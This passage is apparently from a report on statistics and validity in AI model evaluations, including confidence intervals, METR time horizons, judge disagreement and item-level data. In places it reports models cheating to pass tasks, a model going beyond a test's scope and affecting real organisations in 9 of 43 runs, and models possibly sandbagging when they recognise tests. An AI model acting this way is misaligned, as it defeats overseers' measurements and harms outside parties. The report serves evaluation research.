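[r + z²/2n ± z√(r(1 − r)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n)

with z = 1.96 for 95%. A model that passes 19 of 20 items gets an interval of 85% to 105% from the usual formula and 76% to 99% from Wilson's. One that passes all 20 gets 84% to 100%, instead of a margin of zero. A simple Bayesian interval gives nearly the same answer. Neither can rescue a category with almost no items, though. Bowyer and colleagues note that FrontierMath, a test of advanced mathematics, spreads about 300 problems over 23 categories, some with fewer than three.

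Safety teams often hope for a score of zero, for example when they count how often a model helps with a forbidden request. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of seeing no failures in n independent runs is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives p ≈ 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. After 200 runs with no failures, the true rate could therefore still be as high as 1.5%. To bound the rate at 1 in 10,000, a team needs about 30,000 runs with no failures, or about 47,000 runs in total if there is one failure. Luettgau and colleagues mention that one task in some benchmarks can cost hundreds of dollars to run. At $100 a run, 30,000 runs to test one version of a model for one hazard would cost $3 million.

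Measuring the rate of a rare event takes even more data than bounding it. OpenAI forecast that GPT-5.6 Sol would commit 8.6 harassment violations per 100,000 turns. To measure a rate that low to within 20%, a team has to observe about 96 violations, which takes about 1.1 million turns. A team can get that many turns from records of ordinary chat, but not from expert-graded tests of weapons knowledge.

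### Items that resemble one another

All these figures assume independent items, and many tests break that assumption. DROP, a reading test, asks several questions about each passage, so a model that misunderstands a passage will tend to get several wrong. When Miller adjusted DROP's standard error for this, it became about three times as large. The same adjustment nearly doubled the standard error for a mathematics test that repeats its questions in many languages.

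Survey statisticians summarise the effect in a simple formula. If items come in groups of m, and ρ is the correlation between marks within a group, the variance grows by a factor of

1 + (m − 1)ρ

Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, tested such predictions with GSM-Symbolic, a set of school mathematics problems in which each template has many variants with different names and numbers. Qiu repeatedly drew 100 problems and recorded a small open model's score. The scores had a standard deviation of 2.7 points when the problems came from 100 templates, and 9.2 points when they came from 10 templates with 10 variants each. Intervals that ignored the grouping were just as narrow in the second case, and contained the true score only 51% of the time.

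The penalty varies a lot between tests. ρ was about 0.74 for the mathematics templates but only about 0.03 for SWE-bench Verified, a coding test drawn from 12 software projects. Forty coding tasks from two projects still gave about as much information as 26 chosen at random. Qiu also found that an analyst can't reliably correct for this afterwards if the test has very few sources, since two projects show little about how projects differ. Results from earlier models on the same test can supply that information.

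If the invented company's 200 tasks were really 20 attacks on each of 10 practice servers, with a ρ of 0.3, the margin on its 31% would grow from ±6 points to about ±17, giving a range of 14% to 48%. The upper end would be just under the 50% line, and even this range is slightly too narrow because there are only ten servers.

### METR's time horizon

The 50% time horizon, one of the most cited figures in AI, is based on few long tasks and many repeated runs. METR, the non-profit that publishes it, defines it as the length of task that a model completes with a 50% success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. It describes how hard the tasks are, not how long the model works on them. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced the figure and found that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019.

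According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the organisation pays professionals in software, machine learning and cybersecurity to attempt most of the tasks. It averages their successful times to get each task's length. A model then attempts every task six times, and METR fits a logistic curve for its chance of success against the logarithm of the human time. The curve has the form

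chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

where t is the human time, h is the horizon and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the chance is one half.

The curve can be very flat. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* reported a 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes but an 80% horizon of only 27 minutes, which implies a β of about 0.6. On such a curve, small errors in the success rate cause large errors in the horizon. If the model's true success rate on tasks of 4 hours 49 minutes were 60% instead of 50%, its 50% horizon would be twice as long.

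METR estimated a time horizon of at least 16 hours for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, with a 95% interval from 8.5 to 55 hours. The top of the interval is more than six times the bottom, a difference of about 11 months of progress at the recent pace of one doubling every four months. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, citing The Decoder, reports that only 5 of the 228 tasks take people 16 hours or longer.

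The upper end is especially uncertain because METR needs tasks that a model fails to find the limit of its ability. Claude Opus 4.6 had solved some of the hardest tasks in the suite, and its interval ran from 5 to 66 hours. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) quotes METR's David Rein: "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it." The intervals for the two Claude models overlap almost entirely, but the models may still differ in capability. They attempted many of the same tasks, so comparing their results task by task could distinguish them better than comparing their intervals.

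More runs of the same five tasks would help little. METR reports that on tasks near GPT-5's horizon, the model always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If the mixed tasks succeed half the time, the correlation ρ between runs of the same task is about two-thirds. Thirty runs of five tasks then give about as much information as single runs of seven different tasks. METR also has too few tasks to publish a 99% horizon. Estimating one would take many more, all very short, and a few broken tasks could change the answer.

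METR has tried to keep up by writing longer tasks. In January 2026, METR (2026) increased the number of tasks that take people eight hours or more from 14 to 31 and re-estimated 14 models. Most of the new values fell inside the old intervals. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) already described the enlarged suite as nearly saturated, and METR's tracker now labels all measurements above 16 hours on that suite unreliable.

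*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) made a larger revision in November. It added much longer tasks and some open-ended ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) relays a report by The Information that recent models, including GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks of about a working week, and that horizons double every 3.6 months. Longer tasks should tighten the upper limits. The open-ended tasks add a different uncertainty because a program can't mark them. In one, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's staff judged none of them useful.

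### When the scoring rule changes the answer

A confidence interval doesn't cover doubt about how the runs were marked. The marks for GPT-5.6 Sol were in dispute because the model often cheated, passing tasks without doing them as intended. METR estimated its horizon at 11.3 hours, 71 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how it counted those runs. Counting cheats as successes rather than failures raises the estimate. The highest figure is at least 24 times the lowest, a much wider gap than the sampling interval for Mythos Preview. According to Metavert, METR said in June 2026 that it could not produce a robust figure for the model. The three figures were harder to quote than a single number with an ordinary interval, but they were more informative because they showed the most important source of doubt.

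Graders can also disagree when nobody suspects cheating. In *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree*, Im (2026) ran 2,160 simulated customer-service conversations from tau2-bench, a benchmark in which an AI agent handles airline and retail requests. The benchmark marks each conversation by comparing the final database with a correct version. Im also had an AI judge mark the transcripts. The judge gave the same verdict 98.2% of the time when it marked a conversation twice, but it matched the benchmark's mark only 56.2% of the time. Repeating the judge's marking would have made the measurement look very precise without revealing how often the judge and the benchmark disagreed.

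The judge was worst at catching forbidden changes, such as the agent cancelling a reservation against the airline's policy. Human annotators confirmed 11 such cases, and the judge passed 10 or 11 of them, depending on the setup. A judge with a stronger model passed six. When Im gave that judge the policy document, it caught all 11 but failed most of the correct conversations. A simple rule that compared whether the task called for a change with whether one occurred also caught all 11, but it relied on the benchmark's answer key, which a real airline wouldn't have. With only 11 cases, the Wilson interval for the stronger judge's six misses runs from 28% to 79%, so the study shows that judges miss forbidden changes but gives only a rough idea of how often a strong one does.

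Judges can also change more outcomes when they have more freedom. In the preprint *Thumb on the scale*, Epstein (2026) had AI judges rule twice on each of 378 player actions from a scripted wargame. The judges changed 3% to 6% of outcomes when they could only adjust a score from a rulebook, and 14% to 16% when they set the score themselves. A panel of four judges reversed 40 of the rulebook's 378 outcomes, but the number of passes changed by only eight because most of the reversals cancelled out. An overall score can therefore look stable while many individual outcomes change, and a breakdown into small categories would lose much of this cancellation. Epstein has not yet tested whether ordinary grading of AI work behaves the same way.

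Human marks on a small sample can correct a biased judge. Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, warns against running statistical tests directly on AI judges' scores, even when the judge agrees closely with people. In his simulations, the risk of a false finding peaked at "almost perfect" agreement on many of the usual measures. He recommends prediction-powered inference, which in its simplest form is

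corrected score = judge's average on the large set + average of (human mark − judge's mark) on the small set

Suppose an AI judge passes 80% of 1,000 answers. On another 100 answers, which a person also marks, the judge passes eight that the person fails and fails two that the person passes. The judge's pass rate is therefore 6 points too high, and the corrected score is 74%. The margin of error is about ±6.6 points, compared with ±2.5 if the judge's marks are taken as correct and ±8.6 if only the 100 human marks are used. The UK AI Security Institute's *LLM judges on trial* describes another statistical framework for checking AI graders while also answering the evaluation's original question.

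The correction needs human marks for each figure a developer wants to report separately. Arawjo's software does not calculate statistics from fewer than 15 human marks, and 100 marks spread evenly over 20 categories would leave five in each.

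## What an overall score hides and what item-level results show

Two hypothetical models each answer 1,000 questions about medicines, with 100 questions in each of ten categories, such as side effects, allergies and pregnancy. Both score 90%, but Model A gets ten questions wrong in every category, while Model B gets all 100 pregnancy questions wrong and the rest right. Chance can't explain Model B's score of 0 out of 100 on pregnancy, though it often produces low scores in small categories.

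A pharmacy chain whose customers ask the same mix of questions as the test can use the overall score to predict that either model will get about one answer in ten wrong. If another buyer has a different mix, with a share s of questions about pregnancy, Model B will get 1 − s of the answers right, while Model A will still get 90% right.

| Buyer | Questions about pregnancy | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
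| Sports clinic | none | 90% | 100% |
| Pharmacy chain | 10% | 90% | 90% |
| Fertility clinic | 50% | 90% | 50% |
| Maternity ward | all | 90% | 0% |

The overall score also doesn't help the chain decide how to supervise the models. To catch Model A's mistakes, a pharmacist would have to check every answer. She could prevent all of Model B's mistakes by answering only the pregnancy questions herself, which are a tenth of the chain's work.

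Averages are even less informative when someone can choose the question. Suppose the 1,000 items were requests for help with crimes, and a model passed by refusing. Model B would help with every request in one category, so a person planning that crime would get help on the first try. With Model A, he might have to try several times. If each new request had a 10% chance of getting through, ten requests would give him a 65% chance of at least one useful answer. A safety team would want to fix both models, but the 90% score doesn't show what fix each one needs.

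### The case for publishing more than the average

Real systems can fail as Model B does. *Rethink reporting of evaluation results in AI* (Burnell, Schellaert and colleagues, 2023), a policy article in *Science*, described software that classified faces as male or female with 90% accuracy. It misclassified 34.5% of darker-skinned women but only 0.8% of lighter-skinned men. The overall figure also depended on whose faces the testers had chosen, and the software would have scored much higher on light-skinned faces alone.

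An average also gives each task a weight, often one that nobody has justified. BIG-bench is a collection of more than 200 tasks for language models, and its leaderboard counts understanding sports as much as reasoning about causes. In another of the article's examples, an AI system was better overall than six radiologists at screening for breast cancer, but it missed several cancers that all six had found. A hospital that saw only the overall results might replace its radiologists, but the individual errors are a reason to use both.

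Burnell and colleagues asked researchers to break down their results by features likely to affect performance and to explain how they calculated any average. They wanted benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks) to vary those features systematically. They also asked for the result on every item and information about the item.

Item-level results are useful because an author can only break down results by features she has thought of. The article mentions an image classifier that seemed to recognise ships and horses but relied on backgrounds and watermarks. Few testers would have thought to report a separate score for watermarked pictures. An outsider who has each image and its result can look for such patterns even if the original researchers didn't label them.

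Few researchers published item-level results. Burnell and colleagues cited a 2018 analysis that found only 4% of papers at leading AI conferences fully reported their results. Conferences limited space and rewarded high scores, and many researchers feared that others would find flaws in their systems or publish further findings before they could. Burnell and colleagues acknowledged that labelling items takes a lot of work and that small slices of data can produce false patterns, and they recommended choosing the important features in advance where possible.

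### Testing the questions as well as the models

Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue in *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* that releasing item-level data should become the norm. They built an open-source archive, OpenEval, to show that this is feasible. It holds more than 10.7 million responses from 444 models to over 160,000 items. Each entry has the original question, the exact text the model received, the model's settings, its response and one or more scores. Anyone can use the archive or add results to it.

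Analysts can use these records to find faulty questions. They calculate each item's discrimination, the correlation across many models between the mark on that item and the total on all the others. This should be clearly positive, because models that do well on the rest of the test usually do better on the item too. If it is near zero or negative, the question may be ambiguous or the answer key may be wrong, so someone should read the item.

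Jiang and colleagues did this for MMLU, a widely used multiple-choice test, and MMLU-Pro, its harder successor. MMLU-Pro had a smaller share of items with low discrimination, but still had some, even though experts had reviewed its questions. Many of its items had also become easy for models from after June 2024. The estimates for MMLU-Pro barely changed when the researchers expanded the sample from 72 models to 122. The comparison between the two tests is weaker because the researchers used older models for MMLU.

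They also found a test that partly measured the wrong thing, which nobody could have discovered from the models' percentage scores. Task 15 of bAbI, an older set of simple reasoning problems, gives a model facts such as "wolves are afraid of mice" and "Emily is a wolf", then asks what Emily is afraid of. The researchers grouped the items by which models tended to get them right. If the test measured only deduction, the answer's species shouldn't matter. But all 240 items with the answer "sheep" formed one group, 326 of the 332 "wolf" items formed another, and almost all the "mouse" and "cat" items formed a third. Some models were apparently more inclined to name certain animals, perhaps because wolves are frightening in most stories.

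The same method suggests that the usual breakdown by subject, such as separate scores for physics and psychology, may miss the main differences between models. On MMLU-Pro, these differences seemed to depend more on the kind of thinking required, such as calculating in several steps or recalling facts, than on the subject. The finding is tentative because GPT-5 proposed the names for these kinds of thinking and the researchers then revised them. Many models also share training data, so their mistakes aren't independent.

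A larger archive isn't always more useful for item-level analysis. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Measurement Data Bank* lists 92.1 million responses to 8.4 million items, including tests of hacking, sabotage and attacks on email agents. But more than 1.1 million of those items come from a single dataset that has only one model's answers and doesn't mark them as right or wrong, so it can't be used to calculate item discrimination.

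### How one model gets two scores

Even an overall score on a single benchmark can depend on the software that runs the test. *Every Eval Ever* (Batzner, Nelaturu and colleagues, 2026) reports that LLaMA 65B, an early open model from Meta, had published MMLU scores of both 63.7 and 48.8. The two scores came from different evaluation harnesses, the programs that put the questions to a model and mark its answers. MMLU has about 14,000 questions, so sampling error is less than one point and can't explain a 15-point gap.

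Every Eval Ever is a common format for such results and a public database that anyone can contribute to. Each record covers one test run and includes who ran it, which model they tested, how they accessed the model, the settings, and how they calculated the score. Contributors can attach a file with every prompt, response and mark. When two results conflict, the database keeps both. By May 2026 it had more than 200,000 overall scores, covering 22,235 models and 2,273 benchmarks.

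Item-level results can show why two runs of the same test give different scores. Batzner and colleagues reran three models on 14 tests from HELM, a public benchmark suite, and compared the marks item by item with the official ones. On one reasoning test, the open model Pythia scored zero in the official run because its answers were blank. In the rerun it gave answers and scored low, but above zero. Anyone who saw only the official average would have blamed the model's reasoning. On a test of dangerous capabilities, the same fault could make a dangerous model look harmless. On another HELM test, the official run and the rerun used different questions because the order of rows in the source data had changed.

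The records often lack the detail needed for this kind of investigation. For 98% of the results, the database has no information about the platform that ran the model. The temperature setting, which controls how random a model's answers are, appears in only 23% of results when each of the database's 31 source formats counts equally.

*Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) turns these records into pages that people can browse. It combines the test runs from Every Eval Ever with descriptions of benchmarks and models, and traces each score to a specific part of a test. For example, it traces a claim that GPT-5 scores 0.994 on MATH to the model's accuracy on the advanced questions in a subset called MATH-500. Each page also shows whether an outsider could repeat the test, how complete the documentation is, who reported the score, and whether other reports agree.

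When Reuel and colleagues applied this to about 102,000 results, 96.5% of the combinations of model, benchmark and metric lacked at least one basic setting needed to repeat the test. The Evaluation Cards website gives a lower figure, 78%, for a larger set of results. When a developer and an outside group had both tested a model on the same benchmark, the developers' reports contained none of these settings, while the outside groups' reports contained 17% of them on average.

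For 98.2% of the pairs of models and benchmarks, only one party had reported a score, so readers can rarely check one report against another. The researchers could compare scores from several organisations on the same metric in 181 cases, and the scores differed by more than 5% in 94 of them. The researchers did not account for sampling error, so some of these differences may be noise on small tests.

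### What a composite index keeps and loses

Item-level data is a poor way to see how fast AI is improving. Models from different years were often tested on different benchmarks, and the research organisation Epoch AI finds that most benchmarks become too easy within one to three years. Its Epoch Capabilities Index combines 41 benchmarks into one scale to compare models over longer periods.

According to Epoch AI's *Methodology*, the index assumes that a model's expected score on a benchmark is

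expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

where C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α sets how quickly scores rise as capability increases. This is the same S-shaped curve that METR fits for its time horizon. A model scores 50% when its capability equals the benchmark's difficulty.

Suppose α is 0.1 for an easy test and a hard one. An old model scores 88% on the easy test and 12% on the hard one, so its capability is 20 points above the easy test's difficulty and 20 points below the hard test's. A new model scores 98% and 50%. The 50% score puts its capability level with the hard test's difficulty, 20 points above the old model's capability. On the easy test alone, the score rose by only 10 percentage points. Because the old model took both tests, an analyst can also work out that their difficulties are 40 points apart, and can then compare a model that took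 only the easy test with one that took only the hard test.

Epoch estimates every capability, difficulty and slope together, and gives each model a 90% interval. It includes a model only if at least four of its scores are between 10% and 90%, because scores near 0% or 100% provide little information about how capable a model is. It fixes the scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), by researchers at Epoch and Google DeepMind, found that capabilities estimated this way rose roughly in a straight line over time, although the method doesn't use dates.

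Combining tests also reduces noise, just as adding items to a single test does. It doesn't reduce errors that the benchmarks share, for example if developers train their models to do well on public tests in general.

A single scale makes sense only if models that do well on one test tend to do well on others. Epoch AI compared 17 benchmarks and found a median rank correlation of 0.73. The median was 0.79 for benchmarks in the same category and still 0.68 for benchmarks in different categories.

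Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* reports that one dimension explains only about half the variation in benchmark scores. Most of the rest looks like noise, except for a weaker, statistically borderline dimension that separates models good at computer and office tasks from those good at vision and advanced mathematics. Several Claude models were at one end of this second dimension and GPT-5 was at the other, so two models with the same overall score could still suit different jobs.

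The same post discusses why benchmarks agree so well. A single underlying ability may drive them all, in which case a higher index would be a warning about untested skills. Alternatively, developers may be training many separate skills at once, and an untested skill could be much weaker or stronger than the index implies. The scores would look almost the same either way. The post treats the split between Claude and GPT-5 as slight evidence for separate skills, which is a reason to test for a dangerous capability directly rather than rely on the index. Epoch also publishes separate indices for software engineering, mathematics and cybersecurity.

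The units are hard to interpret too. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis*, a forum essay, compares the index to IQ. The size of each step depends on the statistical model, so a rise from 130 to 140 may not be the same improvement as one from 140 to 150. Epoch AI itself calls an index value on its own "an abstract number" and publishes curves that convert it back into benchmark scores. A model at 150 should score about 59% on WeirdML, a test of unusual machine-learning tasks, and 72% on ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles. Readers who have the item-level results can calculate a new average from them, but they can't recover those results from an index value.

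### Objections to releasing every answer

The most serious objection to item-level release is that test questions will leak into training data. A model that has seen the answers will score well without the ability the test is meant to measure. Jiang and colleagues reply that developers can only filter out questions they know about, and that published responses help outsiders investigate suspected leaks. This works only if developers are willing to filter. The researchers also propose stronger protections, such as holding back some items for later tests, giving access only to registered researchers, or releasing everything after a fixed delay. They admit that nobody has yet shown how well these would work in the long run.

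A developer could also publish the marks under item numbers and keep the questions private. Outsiders could then calculate standard errors, compare two models item by item, and find questions with negative discrimination. But they couldn't work out what was wrong with those questions, and they would have missed the problem with bAbI, which they could see only if they knew the answers. Tests about weapons may have to keep their questions private, because the content can be hazardous.

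Cost is a weaker objection for a single developer, because the model's responses already exist after the test. The developer still has to convert, check and upload them, and someone has to pay to maintain a shared archive. Not sharing is also expensive. Batzner and colleagues estimate that repeating the runs in their database would cost hundreds of thousands of dollars, not counting the extra costs of testing AI agents or paying human markers.

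Most readers will never open a file with thousands of model responses. Reuel and colleagues interviewed 12 people who work on AI evaluation, engineering or policy, and those in policy said they had little time to piece together technical details. Evaluation Cards therefore opens with a plain-language summary. When settings are missing, the technical view lists them, while the summary says that nobody has documented how the model was prompted. One interviewee called the time saved "huge". But nobody has tested whether the summaries lead to better decisions, and people in earlier experiments did no better with risk models that were easier to follow. For now, raw results are most likely to benefit analysts who can check a developer's claims on everyone else's behalf.

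## How far a precise test result applies outside the test

Even a complete record of every prompt, answer and mark shows only what a model did in one test, but most decisions depend on what it would do elsewhere. Batalis (2026) recommends in *What Did We Actually Measure?* that people read AI safety evaluations as biologists read experiments, by asking what the researchers measured and which claims those measurements support.

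The invented company found that its model passed 62 of 200 hacking tasks. To call the model a mediocre hacker, the team has to assume that the tasks measure hacking skill and not, for example, familiarity with one kind of server. A test's construct validity is how well it measures what it is meant to measure. The team needs a second assumption to claim that the model would do no better with different tools or more time, and a third to claim that criminals couldn't use it against a bank. The second and third assumptions concern external validity, or how well a result generalises. Epic's sepsis score turned out to lack external validity at the University of Michigan. The margin of ±6.4 points on the company's 31% doesn't account for the possibility that any of these assumptions is wrong.

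### From test items to a skill

*Measuring what Matters* (2025) systematically reviewed 445 articles from leading AI conferences to see how well the creators of language-model benchmarks had dealt with construct validity. About half the articles didn't clearly define what they were trying to measure, and the vast majority fell short of best practice in at least one of five areas, according to *When high scores don't mean high intelligence*, a summary by Bean, Hafner and colleagues, who led the review. Without a definition, readers can't tell what would count as a misleading score, though falling short in one area doesn't in itself make a benchmark misleading.

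A test can also measure a skill it wasn't meant to. Many benchmarks require answers in JSON, a data format, so a model that is bad at writing JSON may score poorly even if it is good at the task being tested. Bean and colleagues suggest checking whether a benchmark's scores agree with those from other benchmarks meant to measure the same thing. This check is limited because Epoch AI found that scores agree almost as well across categories of benchmarks as within them. Scores on two reasoning tests could agree because both tests measure reasoning, or because some models are better at nearly everything.

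Another problem with safety tests is that the easiest behaviour to count may not be the one that matters. Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* (2026) defines a safety evaluation as a test of a model's propensity to cause or contribute to harm, rather than of specific capabilities. Many such tests count refusals. According to Ryan, in *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading*, the company noted that a model could score well by refusing every question about suicide, while giving no support to a person in crisis. The company recommends measuring how often a model complies with harmful requests and how often it rejects harmless ones. These two rates wouldn't show whether the model responds well to people in crisis, so the company also wants psychologists and other specialists to define an appropriate response.

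### Why fixing the conditions narrows the claim

Fixing more of a test's conditions makes the result easier to repeat. If the company specified the model version, the prompt, the software tools, the one-hour limit and the practice servers, another team that copied them should get a score close to 31%. But the result would then directly support a claim only about that model under those conditions.

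The result is narrow because the team held every condition at a single value. It would be just as narrow if the report left those conditions out, but readers couldn't see that. To support a wider claim, the team would have to vary some of the conditions.

Suppose the model's true score varies between reasonable set-ups with a standard deviation of 15 points. If the team runs all 200 tasks in one set-up, its margin for the average across set-ups is about ±30 points, although the margin for the set-up it used is still ±6.4. If it picks five set-ups at random and runs 40 of the tasks in each, the margin for the average falls to about ±15 points, though the estimate for each set-up is less precise. The team also learns how much the set-up matters, which it could not learn by running 200 more tasks in the original set-up.

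Tests of conversations involve the same choice. A fixed script sends every model the same messages, whatever the model answers. In *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations*, Kumari describes Anthropic's alternative, in which a second AI model plays the user and adapts to each answer. In one example, the simulated user presents a romance scam as an attempt to find a partner for a recently widowed relative, and the questions look harmful only when read together.

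These conversations develop differently every time, so other researchers can reproduce the failure rate only approximately, and only if they know which model played the user and how long the conversations were. Length matters because Anthropic counts a conversation as a failure if the model gives an inappropriate response at any point. A model with a 1% chance of doing so in each turn would fail about 5% of five-turn conversations and 18% of twenty-turn ones.

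Larger systems are even harder to test precisely. Anka Reuel, a Stanford researcher who worked on Evaluation Cards, told Huo that each step from testing a model, to testing a whole system, to testing several AI agents together adds sources of variance to the result.

### Why a low score is only a lower bound

Completing a task shows that a model can do at least that much, but a failure shows only that the model did not complete it with the prompt, tools and time it had.

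Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, give an example from an early generation of models. On a benchmark called CyberSecEval 2, GPT-4 Turbo at first exploited only 5% of the software flaws of one type. Researchers on Project Naptime then gave the same model better scaffolding, meaning the tools and instructions around it. It then exploited 71% of the flaws on a single attempt and all of them when it could try several times. Sampling error could not have caused such a large increase.

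Barnett and Thiergart conclude that evaluations cannot set an upper bound on what a model can do, because testers have no principled way to tell whether they have seen the model's best performance. They are right that a model's failure on a test proves very little, but it can still be evidence that the model lacks the ability. A failure after months of work by a skilled team is much better evidence than a failure after an afternoon's work.

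Barnett and Thiergart accept that, for misuse, testers don't need to find everything the model can do, only everything an attacker could get out of it. A developer can help by giving testers advantages that attackers lack, such as a version of the model without safety training, though this stops working if someone steals the model. The argument doesn't extend to a model that pursues harmful aims of its own, since it might use abilities that no human tester had found.

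A success can also mislead, because the model may have cheated or seen the answers in training. METR had trouble with GPT-5.6 Sol, which often passed tasks by cheating. Barnett and Thiergart write that completing a task establishes a capability conclusively, but someone first has to check how the model completed it.

### A simulated network and a defended one

Some testers build simulated networks, often called cyber ranges, in which a model has to carry out an entire attack. Suppose the invented company builds one, and its model completes the attack in 3 of 10 attempts, while its next model succeeds in 6 of 10.

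The first model succeeded in three of ten attempts and the second in six of ten, but these results are weak evidence that the second model is more capable. The 95% Wilson intervals are 11% to 60% for the first model and 31% to 83% for the second, and two equally capable models with a true success rate near 45% would produce a gap at least this large in about a quarter of such comparisons. The three successes are much stronger evidence that the first model can complete this attack without help. At a 30% success rate per attempt, an attacker would have an 83% chance of succeeding at least once in five independent attempts.

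On a defended network the attempts wouldn't be independent, because security staff who noticed the first one could block the rest. They could also stop an attack partway through. If each of an attack's 20 steps carried a 5% chance that staff would notice and end it, only 36% of attacks would escape detection, and a 30% success rate would fall to about 11%. Tests on an unmonitored range can't measure the chance of detection, which could be far higher than 5% at a bank and close to zero at a small firm. The company could learn more by monitoring the range and recording how often the model sets off an alarm before it finishes. It would also have to check whether its engineers had planted easier weaknesses than real networks contain.

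How far a result applies also depends on which safeguards were active during the test. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) describes a test in which the UK AI Security Institute asked Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. The model ran without the cyber safeguards that Anthropic applies to Fable 5, the public version of the model. A success would be evidence about the underlying model, but a reader who wants to know what a criminal could do with Fable 5 needs a separate test of the safeguards.

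The institute had deliberately given the model internet access, as it usually did at the time. In 9 of 43 runs, the model went beyond the intended scope of the test and took actions that affected real people and organisations. These runs are direct evidence, which a sealed simulation could not have provided, that the model will sometimes do this.

The rate of nine in 43 is 21%, with a Wilson interval of 11% to 35%, but it is harder to apply outside the test because it comes from an unrestricted model doing a hacking task with internet access. Most customers use a restricted model for other tasks. The institute no longer enables internet access by default, so its later results won't be directly comparable either.

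### Laboratory novices with AI help

In biology, the largest gap is between answering questions and doing physical work. Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* says that existing tests arguably miss important physical obstacles to making a weapon, and that settling the matter will probably take studies in which people do the laboratory work. Epoch AI still considered Anthropic largely justified in adding precautions, because the tests had shown that the danger was plausible.

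*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports such a study, run in the summer of 2025. The researchers randomly assigned 153 people with little or no laboratory experience to use either the internet only or the internet and AI models. The Anthropic, Google and OpenAI models they used had no safety classifiers. Over eight weeks of four-hour sessions, participants worked alone on five tasks that together modelled the steps for making a virus from a known genetic sequence. The staff who judged the results didn't know which group each participant was in. The main outcome was whether a participant completed the three core tasks.

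| Outcome | With AI | Internet only | Ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three core tasks | 4 of 77 (5.2%) | 5 of 76 (6.6%) | 0.79 (0.24 to 2.62) |
| Cell culture, the first core task | 68.8% | 55.3% | 1.25 |
| A typical task, pooled estimate | not applicable | not applicable | 1.42 (0.74 to 2.62) |

The first row alone is almost uninformative because only nine people finished. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. They later calculated that a trial with so few successes would have had only about a 36% chance of detecting an effect if AI had doubled the odds of completing the core tasks.

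They therefore fitted a statistical model to all five tasks together, using partial pooling. For a typical task of this kind, the estimated success rate with AI was 1.42 times the rate without it, with an interval from about a quarter lower to 2.6 times as high. The estimated probability that AI helped at all was 86%. They chose this analysis after the planned one had proved too weak, so it deserves less trust than a planned result, although other versions of the model gave similar pooled estimates.

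The group with AI also had the higher completion rate at 21 of 22 intermediate steps. This is weaker evidence than 21 independent results would be, because anyone who reaches a late step has already completed the earlier ones, but it suggests that AI helped people get further before they failed.

The trial suggests that mid-2025 models give novices a modest benefit, and that a very large benefit on a typical task is unlikely. It doesn't show whether a novice could complete a whole project. Hong and colleagues provided the laboratory and materials, simplified some of the work, and let participants do the tasks separately. Most participants were undergraduates, who may differ in motivation and persistence from the people a safety team worries about.

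The trial provides no direct estimate for later models. Participants often received wrong answers about genetic sequences, which newer systems may get right, and people may have become better at asking them questions. Hong and colleagues warn against using their result as a worst-case estimate. The result is more useful as a baseline, because another team could repeat the same tasks with a newer model and measure the change.

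The 1.42 figure also does not apply to experts, who can recognise a wrong answer and ask a better question. Both groups of novices rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, perhaps because a video shows how to handle equipment, which an expert already knows. The exercise in which expert teams worked with Mythos 5.2 is more relevant to experts, but its result, 15 working days of effort, is a grader's estimate in a different unit. Nobody can combine it with the 1.42 to work out how much Mythos 5.2 would help a novice. Estimating harm from either figure requires further assumptions about who would try to cause it and what would stop them.

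### Tests that a model recognises

Kumari reports in *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable* that, according to Anthropic's 2026 risk report, models may recognise tests more consistently than researchers believe. A model might then underperform on purpose (sandbag), either because a person told it to or to improve its chances of release.

A simple calculation shows how much this could matter. Suppose a model misbehaves in a share m of test scenarios, recognises a share a of them as tests, and always behaves well in those. Its rate of misbehaviour in the scenarios it takes to be real is then

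m / (1 − a)

If m is 3%, the rate is 6% when the model recognises half the tests, 30% when it recognises 90% of them, and 60% when it recognises 95%. To correct for this, a developer would need a fairly precise estimate of a, the share of tests the model recognises, and Anthropic acknowledges that its ways of measuring recognition are imperfect. More test scenarios would narrow the estimate of m but not the estimate of a.

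Tests can also make a model's behavior look worse than it is in real use. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* describes a study of models with high rates of "metagaming", roughly, reasoning about the test itself. These models respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable test cases. OpenAI thinks this is partly because of what the model believes the test is for. For instance, a model might try to get past a warning if it thinks the warning is part of a puzzle.

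Models that did better in OpenAI's test still tended to do better in real use, so a developer may be able to use a test to choose between two models even when it can't trust the rate the test measures for either. OpenAI adds that scenarios which seemed realistic to one generation of models may look artificial to the next, so developers have to keep checking whether the comparison holds.

### Predicting success on new tasks

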